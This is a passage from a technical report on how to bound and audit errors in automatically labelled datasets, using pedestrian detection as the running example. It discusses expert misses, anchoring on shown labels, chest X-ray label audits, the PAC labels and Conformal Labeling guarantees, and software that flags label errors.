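These calculations assume that the experts are always right, but even careful annotators miss things. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators search each image three times, each time adding objects missed earlier. Experts then checked the finished labels and found that they still omitted 3.8% of the objects in Cityscapes, 6.1% in COCO, 9.3% in Pascal VOC and 11.6% in KITTI. Only one expert checked each image, so these figures exclude any objects that the expert also missed.

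If experts notice only a fraction s of the pedestrians that the labeller missed, the developer has to divide the upper bound by s. The required sample then grows from 15,000 crops to about 16,700 at s = 0.9 and to 30,000 at s = 0.5. The developer can estimate s by mixing in crops that are known to show a pedestrian, perhaps because a later frame shows the same person clearly. These crops should be as difficult as the labeller's likely misses, since experts may notice everyone by day but only half the people at night.

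Experts can also make the opposite mistake. An expert who wrongly sees a pedestrian in one of every 5,000 empty crops will report about three false misses in a sample of 15,000, which is enough to make a perfect labeller fail the check.

Some of the disagreement between experts comes from the images themselves. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays without seeing the patients' histories or reports. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.67 for fluid around the lung but only 0.15 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The same radiologists agreed more closely when they labelled the written reports instead, with kappa between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four main findings.

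A senior radiologist settled the disagreements about the images. Fytas and colleagues then tested which simple rules would have given similar results. Counting a finding as present if either radiologist saw it matched the senior radiologist's decisions closely, with a kappa of about 0.90 for atelectasis. Requiring both to see it gave a kappa of only 0.21. For pedestrians, this favours labelling a crop as a pedestrian if either expert sees one, or at least sending it to a third expert. A majority vote that discards a pedestrian seen by only one expert could hide the misses the audit is looking for.

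The third expert also needs the written definition. A practitioner interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues described supervisors changing annotations because they interpreted the rules differently. Such changes replace one interpretation with another and don't make the labels more accurate.

### Labels already on the screen

It is quicker to show experts the automatic label and ask whether it is right. But people tend to accept an answer they have already seen, which makes the automatic labeller look more accurate than it is.

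Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people catch wrong suggestions. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value "according to the AI", although the researchers had prepared the values and planted errors in some. Each worker saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong value.

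The workers caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the values copied from the wrong cell, but just 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the written rules for a valid figure. A similar check of pedestrian labels might catch most of the obvious mistakes but miss wrong decisions about, for example, construction workers.

Beck and colleagues also varied the conditions at random. When workers had to type in the correct value after rejecting one, they rejected fewer values. They accepted more wrong values and rejected fewer right ones, which is a bad trade-off for a safety audit. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three values all right or all wrong. Workers who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong values.

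Because every worker saw a suggestion, the experiment cannot show how many errors workers would have made without one. Penquitt and colleagues, whose annotators normally saw a proposed class for each object, also collected answers without a proposal for a small set of objects. Showing the proposal raised average support for the proposed class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, 7.0 in Pascal VOC and 6.1 in Cityscapes, but did not raise it in KITTI. A statistical correction reduced the effect on kitchen objects to 7.2 points but hardly changed it in Cityscapes. The proposals came from other annotators, so the problem is not limited to suggestions from software.

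Neither study tested specialists. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers leaned towards a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, and cautions that experts may behave differently. Until someone shows that they do, it is safer to hide the automatic label from the person checking.

Adding more reviewers does not solve the problem if they all see the same label. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), three radiologists independently reviewed each X-ray, but each saw the labels that a language model had extracted from the report. They could agree with all of the labels, mostly agree, or disagree, and were told to choose "Agree Mostly" when the labels were plausible. All three may find a wrong label plausible, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three matching answers given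 without seeing the labels.

Another option is to record the person's own answer before showing them the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels the attributes of speakers from text, does this to keep the first judgement independent. The second look can catch labels the person missed. When an expert reviewed cases of disagreement, the original human labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but recall was often around 0.5. Human omissions were most likely in these cases, so recall across the whole dataset was probably higher.

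In an audit, though, revealing the label can bias the error count. Experts will mostly reconsider the crops on which they disree with the labeller, so the changes they make will mostly increase agreement with it. The developer should count errors from the answers experts gave before seeing the labels, and send the disagreements to a third expert who doesn't know which answer came from the software.

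### Audits of automatically labelled datasets

Most published audits of this kind concern chest X-rays. In the large public collections, software labels each X-ray from the radiologist's written report, without analysing the image.

Oakden-Rayner's review covered ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 images. Under the permissive rule, only 14% of the "emphysema" labels were right. Most of the images with that label showed air trapped under the skin, which doctors also call emphysema, instead of the lung disease. Labels for a collapsed lung were 90% right overall, but 60% right among images without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. A model trained on these labels could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

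This audit examined only images that had the label being checked, so it measured precision but not recall. "Hernia" labels were 94% right, yet Oakden-Rayner found many unlabeled hernias while browsing the images. The sample was also small for a safety claim, since even 50 correct labels out of 50 would give an upper bound of about 6% on the error rate.

Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, measured the recall of the public labels for enlarged hearts in the MIMIC-CXR collection. Radiologists identified 1,080 X-rays showing an enlarged heart, and only 14 of these had a positive public label, a recall of 1.3%. The radiologists could read the reports, which should have brought their answers closer to the labels, so the checking method is unlikely to explain the gap.

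Most of the cases were missed because the doctor's report did not mention the condition, which the study counted as negative. This happened in 1,011 of the 1,066 missed cases, and better software for reading reports would not recover them. In the other 55, the report explicitly ruled the condition out.

The same study shows why sampling weights matter. Its sample contained equal numbers of X-rays with and without the condition, and 14 of the 16 positive labels were correct, a precision of 87.5%. But the 1,080 X-rays with the condition appear to be all those found among 14,200 examinations, so each X-ray without it represents about 12 such examinations. Counting each of the two wrong labels 12 times reduces the precision to about 37%. This estimate is rough because it rests on two errors and the X-rays without the condition were chosen to resemble those with it in age and other respects.

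Fytas and colleagues found a smaller gap in their Cambridge data. Across 12 findings, the reports were negative for 59% of the findings that radiologists marked as present in the images, and the radiologists judged 40% of the reports' positive findings to be absent from the images. People labelled both the images and the reports, so software errors cannot explain the difference. The senior radiologist attributed many of the disagreements to labelling the images without the clinical history that the doctors who wrote the reports had. A mismatch is therefore not always a labelling error, and a developer has to decide which source matches the component's intended use.

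Software adds errors of its own. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe an X-ray labelled "pneumonia" whose report says there is nothing to suggest pneumonia. The two radiologists in their audit disagreed with many of the public labels in MIMIC-CXR and another large collection, CheXpert.

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the quality of automatic labels for driving data before people corrected them. The dataset contains 20,000 clips from vehicles run by the self-driving company Motional. General-purpose Google models selected unusual situations and wrote explanations of what the vehicle did and what could have happened if it had acted differently. Human experts confirmed 81.72% of the selected situations. They agreed with 84.69% of the labels for driving decisions and 76.11% of those for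 alternative actions.

Huang and colleagues state that these figures describe the automatic labels before correction, not the accuracy of the final ones. A developer could easily quote the work people put into correcting labels as if it measured the accuracy of the result. A second expert audited the labels for decisions and alternatives, and the team removed cases that remained ambiguous. The final labels are probably better than the automatic ones, but the published figures do not show by how much.

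The figures may also overstate agreement because experts reviewed the models' answers instead of producing their own, a weakness shared by other checks in which people see the label first. For the selection of situations, they saw only clips that the model had scored at least 5 out of 10 for difficulty, so the 81.72% does not cover the unusual situations that the model rejected. Removing ambiguous cases may also leave the dataset short of the scenes that are hardest to judge. To measure the final error, the team would have to draw a random sample after all corrections, include rejected clips, and give it to experts who had not seen any of the labels.

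## Accepting automatic labels under a statistical guarantee

An audit accepts or rejects the whole pool, even when nearly all the errors are in a small group of difficult crops. It can be cheaper to keep the labels that are probably right and have people label the rest.

Developers often accept automatic labels whose confidence is above a fixed threshold, but such a threshold doesn't guarantee a limit on how many accepted labels are wrong. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) tested accepting a language model's label whenever its stated uncertainty was below 10%, with experts labelling everything else. In the finished datasets, 3.0% of labels were wrong for one set of news articles and 10.1% for a set of headlines about global warming.

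Three methods instead choose the threshold using an expert-labelled sample, and each comes with a theorem that limits a different measure of the resulting error. Suppose a developer accepts 600,000 automatic labels, of which 6,000 are wrong, and experts label the other 400,000 items correctly. Then 1% of the accepted labels are wrong, but only 0.6% of the labels in the complete dataset. Threshold-based auto-labelling limits the first percentage, and probably approximately correct labels limit the second. Conformal Labeling limits the average of the first percentage over many repetitions of the procedure.

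### Threshold-based auto-labelling

Commercial services such as Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth inspired the version of this method that *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* analysed. It works in rounds:

1. People label a random validation set from the pool and a small random training set.
2. The software trains a model on the training set.
3. For each possible confidence threshold, it measures the model's error on the validation items that score above the threshold and adds a safety margin. It chooses the lowest threshold at which the total is within the error limit, ignoring thresholds with too few items above them.
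4. It accepts the model's labels for all pool items above the threshold and removes those items from the pool. It also removes the validation items above the threshold, so that the validation set still resembles what is left.
5. People label another batch, chosen from the items the model is least sure about. The software adds these to the training set and returns to step 2.

The accepted labels never enter the training set, so the model cannot reinforce its own mistakes as it can in self-training.

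Because each round deals only with the points earlier rounds left unlabelled, a weak model can label far more points than its accuracy suggests. In the paper's illustration, one class forms a circle and the other forms a larger circle around it. The model can only separate classes with a straight line, and even the best line misclassifies about half the points. However, a line near the edge of the larger circle cuts off points that all belong to one class, and once those are removed, another line can cut off more. With an error limit of 1%, one model with one threshold labelled about 25% of the points, while the repeated procedure labelled almost all of them with less than 1% wrong.

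The paper's theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the developer chooses δ. In simplified form,

error among accepted labels ≤ Σᵢ (aᵢ/A)(vᵢ + bᵢ) + c.

Here aᵢ is the number of labels accepted in round i, A is the total accepted, and vᵢ is the error on the validation items above that round's threshold. The terms bᵢ and c allow for the chance that the validation items or the accepted items were unrepresentative. They shrink as the numbers of items grow. They are larger when the model is complex, because it has more ways to fit the data by luck, and when a round accepts only a small share of the remaining items.

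The main part of bᵢ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of validation items in the round. To keep this excess error to about ε, the developer needs a number of validation labels proportional to 1/ε² in every round. Ignoring the constant, that is 10,000 labels for an ε of 1% and 1,000,000 for an ε of 0.1%, which is the size of the whole pool in the running example.

An audit that finds no errors needs only about 3/ε labels. The theorem requires more because it covers any model the software might train, at any error rate. The paper also proves that too small a validation set leaves at least a one-in-four chance of underestimating the error by more than ε. The size needed to avoid this is proportional to σ²/ε², where σ² is the variance of the errors. When nearly all labels are right, σ² roughly equals the error rate, so for error rates near ε the size needed grows only as 1/ε.

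The experiments show how much the safety margin matters.

| Data and error limit | Validation labels | Error and coverage without margin | Error and coverage with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 1% | 2,000 | 1.3%, 97% | 0.5%, 97% |
| Film reviews, 5% | 1,000 | 4.7%, 93% | 1.6%, 70% |
| Photographs in 200 classes, 10% | 10,000 | 13.4%, 44% | 9.0%, 32% |

On the photographs, 10,000 validation labels and up to 10,000 training labels were enough to label about a third of the pool automatically. With 2,000 validation labels, the method accepted no automatic labels. The software set a separate threshold for each class, and 2,000 validation labels provide only about ten per class. A developer who wants separate thresholds for rare road conditions would face the same shortage of labels.

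The margin in these tests was a quarter of a standard deviation, much less than the theorem requires, so the results in the last column are experimental evidence and not a guarantee. With only 100 validation labels, the error on the synthetic points was 3.1%, three times the limit, even with the margin.

Colander, a successor from *Pearls from Pebbles* (2024), keeps the rounds but learns a new confidence score in each one to accept as many labels as possible within the error limit. The paper's example is an image classifier that is right only 55% of the time, with an error limit of 5%. Such a model is useful for labelling only if its scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* that Colander's safety margin also helps in experiments but does not guarantee that the error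 stays within the limit.

### Probably approximately correct labels

Probably approximately correct (PAC) labeling limits the share of wrong labels in the completed dataset, which includes both expert and automatic labels. The developer chooses the limit ε and the acceptable chance α of exceeding it. With ε = 1% and α = 5%, the method has at least a 95% chance of producing a dataset in which at most 1% of the labels are wrong. It needs an uncertainty score for each automatic label, such as one minus the confidence score.

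1. Draw random items from the pool and have experts label them.
2. For each possible threshold u, let L(u) be the number of wrong automatic labels with an uncertainty of u or less, divided by the size of the whole pool. Use the sample to calculate an upper bound on L(u) that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
3. Start with the most certain label and move towards the least certain. Let û be the first uncertainty at which the upper bound exceeds ε.
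4. Accept the automatic labels with an uncertainty below û and have experts label everything else.

A developer who calculates thousands of upper bounds would normally have to make each one much stricter. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, some may well be, and the software might pick a threshold with one of those bounds. The usual correction for 1,000 thresholds would allow each bound only a 0.005% chance of being too low.

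PAC labels need no such correction because L(u) is monotone, meaning that accepting more automatic labels can add errors but never remove them. In their proof, Candès and colleagues define u* as the lowest uncertainty at which the true L(u) exceeds ε. u* is unknown but fixed, because the pool and its labels do not change. If û is no higher than u*, the developer accepts only labels with uncertainty below u*, so the error is within the limit.

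The method can therefore fail only if û is higher than u*. In that case, the upper bound at u* was ε or less, because û is the first point at which the bound exceeds ε. But the true L(u*) is more than ε, so the bound at u* was too low, which happens with probability at most α. The bounds at all other thresholds can be wrong without affecting the guarantee. The proof holds only if the developer stops at the first threshold that fails, even if a later bound passes.

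Candès and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on each of several datasets, with both ε and α set to 5%. The language model GPT-4o labelled the texts, and the image classifier ResNet-152 labelled the photographs. The last column gives the error that 95% of the runs did not exceed.

| Task | Labeller's own error | Items that needed no expert | Error in the completed dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
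| Stance of headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet v2 photographs | 35.3% | 39.1% | 4.7% |

The method met its limit in every row, but the savings did not depend only on the labeller's accuracy. GPT-4o was wrong on 18.6% of the misinformation items and saved 18.1% of the expert labels, while ResNet-152 was wrong on 35.3% of the ImageNet v2 photographs and saved 39.1%, probably because ResNet-152's uncertainty scores were better at picking out its errors.

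*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to three sources of labels. A cheap model labels the items with the least uncertainty, a slower and better model labels the next group, and people label the rest. On a set of mathematics problems, this cost 78.5% less than using only experts and kept the error below 5%.

### Calibrating the confidence score

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the real frequency of correct labels, so that about 90% of labels with 90% confidence are correct. None of the three methods needs a calibrated score to keep its error within the limit, because each compares the scores with expert labels. But a poor score can make a method much less useful. Huang and colleagues ran Conformal Labeling on photographs with two different uncertainty scores and a target of 5% wrong labels. The method met the target with both, but it accepted 64% of the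 correct labels with one score and only 12% with the other.

Correcting the uncertainty scores helps only if it changes the order of the items. Rescaling every score in the same way keeps the order, so the method accepts the same items. Suppose a labeller gives many day and night crops an uncertainty of 10%, but mislabels 2% of these day crops and 30% of these night crops. A threshold cannot separate the two groups because their scores are the same. If the developer changes the scores to 2% and 30%, the method sends the night crops to people first.

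Candès and colleagues use a procedure of this kind, called multicalibration. Experts label a small subset, and the software divides it into groups and into ranges of uncertainty. For each combination of group and range, it compares the average uncertainty with the share of wrong labels and adds the difference to the scores. Because an item may belong to several groups, it repeats this until all the differences are small. It then applies the corrections to the rest of the pool. For the articles on political bias, with five groups of news sources and three ranges, the share of items that needed no expert rose from 13.7% to 16.7%.

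Combining two labellers saved more expert labels than using either alone. On the same articles, GPT-4o alone saved 13.8% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, saved 8.4%. Adding a small model, trained to choose a labeller for each article and estimate the uncertainty of the resulting label, raised the saving to 41.6%.

### Conformal Labeling

PAC labels limit the error rate across the whole dataset, but the experts' labels lower that rate, so many of the automatic labels can still be wrong. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, 12.9% of the automatic labels accepted by PAC labels with a 5% limit were wrong. Their method, Conformal Labeling, controls the expected share of wrong labels among the automatic labels the developer accepts. It assumes that the calibration items and the pool come independently from the same source, which is reasonable if the developer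 draws the calibration set at random from the pool.

Experts first label the calibration set of n items, and the developer notes the n₀ items on which the labeller was wrong. For each remaining label in the pool, the software counts how many of these known wrong labels have a lower uncertainty. If the count is k, the label's p-value is

p = (k + U)/(n₀ + 1),

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. (The formula has an extra term for equal uncertainties.) A small p-value means that the labeller is more certain of this label than of nearly all its known mistakes. If the label is in fact wrong, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of wrong labels, so its chance of a p-value of 0.1 or less is 10%.

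The software then has to determine how many labels to accept. Suppose it accepts the j labels with the smallest p-values from a pool of m, and the largest of those p-values is p. If all m labels were wrong, about mp of them would have p-values of p or less, so mp/j is a cautious estimate of the share of accepted labels that are wrong. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, uses the largest j for which this estimate is at most the target α.

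For a good labeller, the estimate is far too cautious. If only 5% of the labels are wrong, it is 20 times too high. Conformal Labeling therefore uses the calibration set to estimate the share of wrong labels as (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1), and accepts the largest number j that satisfies

p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ α × (j/m) × (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1),

where p₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest p-value.

Huang and colleagues prove that the expected share of wrong labels among those accepted is at most

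α × [1 − (1 − π)ⁿ⁺¹],

where π is the labeller's true error rate. This is never more than α. For a given n₀, the standard theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share to α times (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1) times the fraction of the pool's labels that are wrong. That fraction is π on average, and π times the average of (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1) works out as the expression in square brackets. The correction factor can be too large in one calibration set and too small in another, but the average stays within the target.

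Suppose the calibration set has 999 items and the labeller is wrong on 49 of them. The correction factor is 1,000/50 = 20. With a target α of 5%, α times the factor is 1, so the condition becomes p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ j/m. This is always true for j = m, because no p-value exceeds 1, so the software accepts every label. Accepting them all is reasonable because the estimated error rate of the whole pool is 50/1,000, which equals the target.

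With a target of 1%, α times the factor is 0.2. Accepting every label would require all the p-values to be at most 0.2, which will not happen in a large pool that contains wrong labels. Accepting 80% of the pool would require 80% of the p-values to be at most 0.16. About 16% of the wrong labels would then be accepted, making up 0.16 × 5% = 0.8% of the pool, or 1% of the accepted labels.

In experiments on a set of mathematics problems, where the labeller was wrong 5.2% of the time and the target error rate was 5%, the correction raised the share of correct labels accepted from 0.4% to 95%. On average, 4.7% of the labels that Conformal Labeling accepted were wrong. On ImageNet, where the labeller was wrong 26.7% of the time and the target was 10%, Conformal Labeling accepted 65% of all labels, and 9.8% of those were wrong.

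These are averages over 1,000 repetitions, while a developer usually labels a pool once. In one test with 1,000 calibration items and a target of 10%, the share of wrong labels exceeded the target in 48% of the runs, but it was at most 11.4% in 90% of them. With only ten calibration items, the limit that held in 90% of the runs rose to 21.4%. A safety case should therefore not cite the target of Conformal Labeling as a maximum error.

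The theorem also applies only to a single selection with a fixed labeller. When Huang and colleagues used Conformal Labeling to set the thresholds in the repeated rounds of threshold-based auto-labelling, 5.6% of the accepted labels were wrong, above the 5% target. Colander met the target, with 3.5% wrong, but covered 84% of the pool, compared with 94% for Conformal Labeling.

### What a 1% limit permits

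In their usual form, all three methods count every wrong label equally. A 1% limit on a million labels permits 10,000 errors, enough to miss half of the 20,000 pedestrians, including every one at night. The labeller in the running example makes only 1,000 errors. A random sample of 1,000 crops would contain about one of them, so both PAC labels and Conformal Labeling would almost certainly accept all of its labels. No expert would check the rest of the pool, so nearly all the misses would remain.

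With PAC labels, the developer can fix this simply by redefining the error. A label now counts as wrong only if the crop shows a pedestrian and the label is "no pedestrian". To miss at most 1% of the pedestrians, the developer sets ε to 200 in 1,000,000, or 0.02%. The proof holds without change because accepting fewer automatic labels still cannot add errors.

The stricter limit needs a much larger sample. With 31,500 randomly drawn crops, the exact binomial bound used for audits is within 0.02% for two missed pedestrians but not for three. The method therefore ranks the misses in the sample by the labeller's uncertainty, lowest first, and accepts only the labels that are more certain than the third miss.

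Suppose 950 of the labeller's 1,000 misses are among its 50,000 least certain crops. The experts will find about 32 misses in the sample, and an audit would reject the whole pool. Under the PAC rule, there is a 79% chance that the third miss is among those 50,000 crops. If it is, experts label at most 50,000 more crops, and the developer keeps the other automatic labels.

If the labeller is instead just as confident about its misses as about its other labels, the third miss comes, on average, after about 10% of the pool, and people have to label the remaining 90%. The guarantee still holds, but automatic labelling saves the developer little work. This may well happen with a labeller that treats a dark crop as an ordinary empty street.

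A separate limit for night pedestrians requires a separate sample of dark crops, slightly larger than in an audit because the method can draw the same crop twice. If the developer sets limits for ten conditions, each with a 5% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 50%. Monotonicity removes the need to correct for many thresholds, but a correction for many conditions is still needed, so each condition would need an α of 0.5% to keep the chance of any failure within 5%.

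Conformal Labeling also lets the developer redefine the error. Huang and colleagues found that the share of wrong labels in one exam subject could exceed the target even when the overall share did not. Running the method separately for each subject corrected this. Similarly, a developer concerned with missed pedestrians could apply the method only to the 981,000 crops marked "no pedestrian", with a target of 0.02%. If 4,999 calibration crops contain no missed pedestrian, the correction factor is 5,000 and the method accepts every label.

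But by the rule of three, finding no misses in a sample of that size does not rule out nearly 600 misses overall. If the labeller had missed 400 pedestrians, about twice the target, there would be a 13% chance of finding none of those misses in the calibration set and accepting all its labels. This is consistent with the theorem because the method would accept fewer labels with other calibration sets, which brings down the average across calibration sets.

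Testing a component with PAC labels can require more true labels than other methods. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) used PAC labels to limit the probability of failures that a test has not yet revealed. This took 3,297 true labels on average, compared with 3,045 for a version in which every label was true, because part of the permitted error had to cover the labeller's mistakes. Another version used audited labels to correct the estimate of the failure probability and needed 896. A developer who needs a failure rate but not the labelled dataset may do better with that kind of correction.

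### Samples without errors

The guarantee for PAC labels is only as good as the upper bound in step 2. Many statistical programs use the normal approximation,

upper bound = average error + 1.645 × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the errors in a sample of n items and 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the sample contains no errors, both the average and s are zero, so the upper bound is zero. The software then accepts every label, however strict the limit.

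This outcome is likely when errors are rare. A random sample of 1,000 crops has a 37% chance of containing none of the labeller's 1,000 missed pedestrians. With a limit of 0.02%, the developer would then accept five times as many misses as the limit allows, and this would happen 37% of the time instead of the promised 5%. For the same sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%, or 3,000 missed pedestrians. That is above the limit, so the software would accept none of the labels.

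Candès and colleagues used a bound that is valid for any sample size in their main tests with categories. When they repeated those tests with the normal approximation, the errors rose to between 5.1% and 5.9%, above the 5% limit. The approximation was only slightly wrong because those errors were common. Zeng and colleagues use the normal approximation in their basic method but name alternatives that are valid for small samples. For missed pedestrians, the exact binomial bound is safer if every crop has the same chance of selection. The safety margin in threshold-based auto-labelling has the same weakness as the normal approximation. It is a multiple of a standard deviation, so it falls to zero when the validation items above the threshold contain no errors.

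A calibration set without errors causes a different problem for Conformal Labeling. With no known wrong labels for comparison, every p-value is the random number U, and the uncertainty scores have no effect on which labels the software accepts. Huang and colleagues tested this on 164 programming problems with a labeller that made only one mistake, using 100 problems for calibration and a target of 1%. Whenever the mistake was not in the calibration set, the method accepted all 64 remaining labels, including the wrong one, so 1.6% of the accepted labels were wrong.

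### Expert errors and changing data

The guarantees assume that the experts' labels are correct. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* assumes an expert who never makes a mistake, and the PAC labels method measures error as disagreement with the experts. As in an audit, the upper bound on the error is too low if the experts overlook some of the labeller's misses.

With PAC labels, expert errors matter a second time, because experts also supply the final labels for the most difficult items. In the example with 50,000 uncertain crops, suppose the experts overlook 20% of the 950 pedestrians that the labeller missed in those crops. Another 190 pedestrians then go unlabelled, almost as many as the whole limit of 200, but the guarantee doesn't count them as errors. The developer should measure how often the experts miss people in such crops and subtract the expected number of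 misses from the limit before running the method.

The guarantees also apply only to the pool from which the developer drew the sample. If the same labeller processes recordings from another country, the old threshold carries no guarantee, even if the labeller's scores look similar. Huang and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by calibrating on ordinary photographs and labelling artificially brightened ones. With a target error rate of 10%, about 11.7% of the accepted labels were wrong. They describe the method as robust to moderate changes, but the average error rate exceeded the target at every level of brightening.

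Drawing a new sample for each new pool solves this if the data arrive in large batches. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) proposes a method for data that change continuously. Its example is labelling cell types on microscope slides, where the mix of cells changes as a pathologist moves across the tissue. The software lists the plausible types for each cell and labels the cell automatically only if the list has no more than one type. Experts label a random 10% of every batch. If the lists omit the true type too often, the software makes them longer for later batches, which sends more cells to people.

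Over a long series of batches, this method keeps the share of wrong automatic labels within the target, however the data change. In tests on slides of the pancreas, lung and ovary with a target of 10%, up to 70% of the cells could be labelled without an expert. One version gives a separate guarantee for each true cell type, so that a low error rate on frequent types cannot mask a high one on a rare type. A similar version for road images could give a separate guarantee for pedestrians. But Zhang and colleagues guarantee only a long-run average, so a month of night recordings can still contain many more errors than the target allows.

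Apart from these slides, the evidence comes mostly from photographs, texts, examination questions and mathematics or programming problems, usually with limits of 5% or 10%. None of the tests used road footage or a limit as low as 0.02%. Among the safety guidance, AMLAS predates all three methods, and ISO/IEC 5259-4 predates PAC labels and Conformal Labeling. A medical device manufacturer could propose one of these methods under the IEC specification, but would have to justify the definition of an error, the upper bound, the accuracy of the experts and the pool the sample came from.

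## Finding wrong labels with software

Random sampling can show how many labels are wrong, but it finds them slowly. In the running example, an expert looks at about 1,000 random crops to find one missed pedestrian. Software can shorten the search by flagging the labels most likely to be wrong, so people review only those. The simplest programs test labels against rules about size and motion, while others compare them with the output of a second model.

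### Rules about size and motion

Road recordings are sequences, so the labels in one frame limit what is plausible in the next. If a pedestrian has a box in frames 1 to 10 and again from frame 12, the missing box in frame 11 is almost certainly an error. A program can find such cases as follows:

1. Link boxes that overlap strongly from one frame to the next, so that each object gets a track.
2. Calculate the length, gaps, speeds and box sizes of each track.
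3. Flag any track that breaks a rule, such as a car that changes length or a pedestrian who vanishes for one frame.

Someone has to set the limits for these rules. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a program that learns them from existing labels instead. Fixy gives each box volume and speed a value for how common it is for that class of object, then scores a track by averaging the logarithms of these values. A higher score means a more ordinary track. For example, a lorry detected in two frames might get 0.37 and 0.39 for its volumes and 0.21 for its speed, so its score is (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3 = −1.17.

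To look for objects that annotators missed, Fixy runs a detector on the laser data and discards every track that already has a human label. It ranks the remaining tracks from most to least ordinary, because a detection that keeps the size and speed of a lorry from frame to frame is probably a real lorry, while one that keeps changing size is probably a false detection.

Kang and colleagues tested Fixy on labels from commercial annotators. In the Lyft driving scenes where they found omissions, 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked tracks were objects the annotators had missed, compared with 32% to 39% for hand-written rules. In the Toyota Research Institute's data, Fixy found a motorcycle that was visible for less than a second and that both the annotators and an internal audit had missed.

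Kang and colleagues checked one 15-second scene exhaustively to measure how many missing labels Fixy failed to find. The scene contained 24 missing tracks, and Fixy ranked 18 of them (75%) among the top ten for their class. Even if the 24 tracks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 53% to 90%. The team could not repeat the measurement on the Lyft data because it had too many errors to list.

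Rules of this kind work best on errors that appear in some frames but not others. They cannot flag a pedestrian who has no track, and Fixy can find that person only if its detector does. An error that stays the same throughout a track can also go undetected. For example, if every box on a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 1 metre too far forward, the boxes still move at 30 metres per second and keep their size.

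Finding that error requires going back to the sensor data. Justo Miro and colleagues, who traced such shifts to the time a laser scanner takes to complete a sweep, correct them like this:

1. For each box in a track, estimate the object's position, heading, speed, turn rate and acceleration.
2. Predict each box from the one before, assuming a constant turn rate and acceleration, and penalise any difference.
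3. Use the time at which the scanner recorded each laser point to move the point to where it would have been at the box's timestamp.
4. Penalise boxes that leave these moved points outside or far from their sides.
5. Adjust all the estimates to make the total penalty as small as possible.

On ten sequences from each of three datasets, the corrected boxes contained 18% to 30% more of the moved points than the original boxes. This is weak evidence, because the method chooses positions that contain as many of those points as possible. The study also had no independent measurement of the vehicles' positions, so its figure of up to 2.5 metres is the distance between the original and corrected boxes.

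The direction of the shifts is more convincing. In the Argoverse 2 dataset, the scanners recorded points up to 100 milliseconds after the reference time, and the original boxes tended to be too far forward. In the other two datasets, the scanners recorded most of the traffic before the reference time, and the boxes tended to be too far back. A timing error would produce this difference.

The method is not yet practical for a large pool. Justo Miro and colleagues call the computing time for a complete dataset intractable, and many datasets do not record the time of each laser point. They also used the Argoverse 2 sequences with the fastest traffic, so the typical error in that dataset is probably smaller than in their sample.

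### Comparing labels with a model's predictions

A second model can predict each label, and software can flag the labels that differ most from the predictions. A common measure of this difference is the loss, −ln of the probability that the model gives to the assigned label. Suppose the model gives a crop a 97% probability of showing a pedestrian. The loss is −ln 0.03 = 3.5 if the label is "no pedestrian" and −ln 0.97 = 0.03 if the label is "pedestrian". People review the crops with the highest losses first.

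Large networks can memorise wrong labels, so the model should not learn from the labels it will check. A developer can divide the pool into five parts, train on four, check the fifth, and repeat this for each part. But the four training parts contain the same systematic errors as the fifth. The effect of these errors is easy to calculate for an idealised learner whose predictions match the share of each label among similar crops.

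| Where the labeller's 1,000 misses are | Loss of a wrong label | Loss of a correct "pedestrian" label |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered over all pedestrians | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Half of all night pedestrians | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All night pedestrians in dark clothing | Close to 0 | None in this group |

In the second case, the loss cannot separate right labels from wrong ones. In the third, the wrong labels look like some of the best in the pool, so they go to the bottom of the list.

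The two components compared in the discussion of test labels illustrate the same problem. The one with independent errors raised 980 supposed false alarms, all of them unlabelled pedestrians, so reviewing those alarms would repair 98% of the label errors. The component that shared the labeller's errors raised none, so a developer who used it as a checker could wrongly conclude that the labels were clean.

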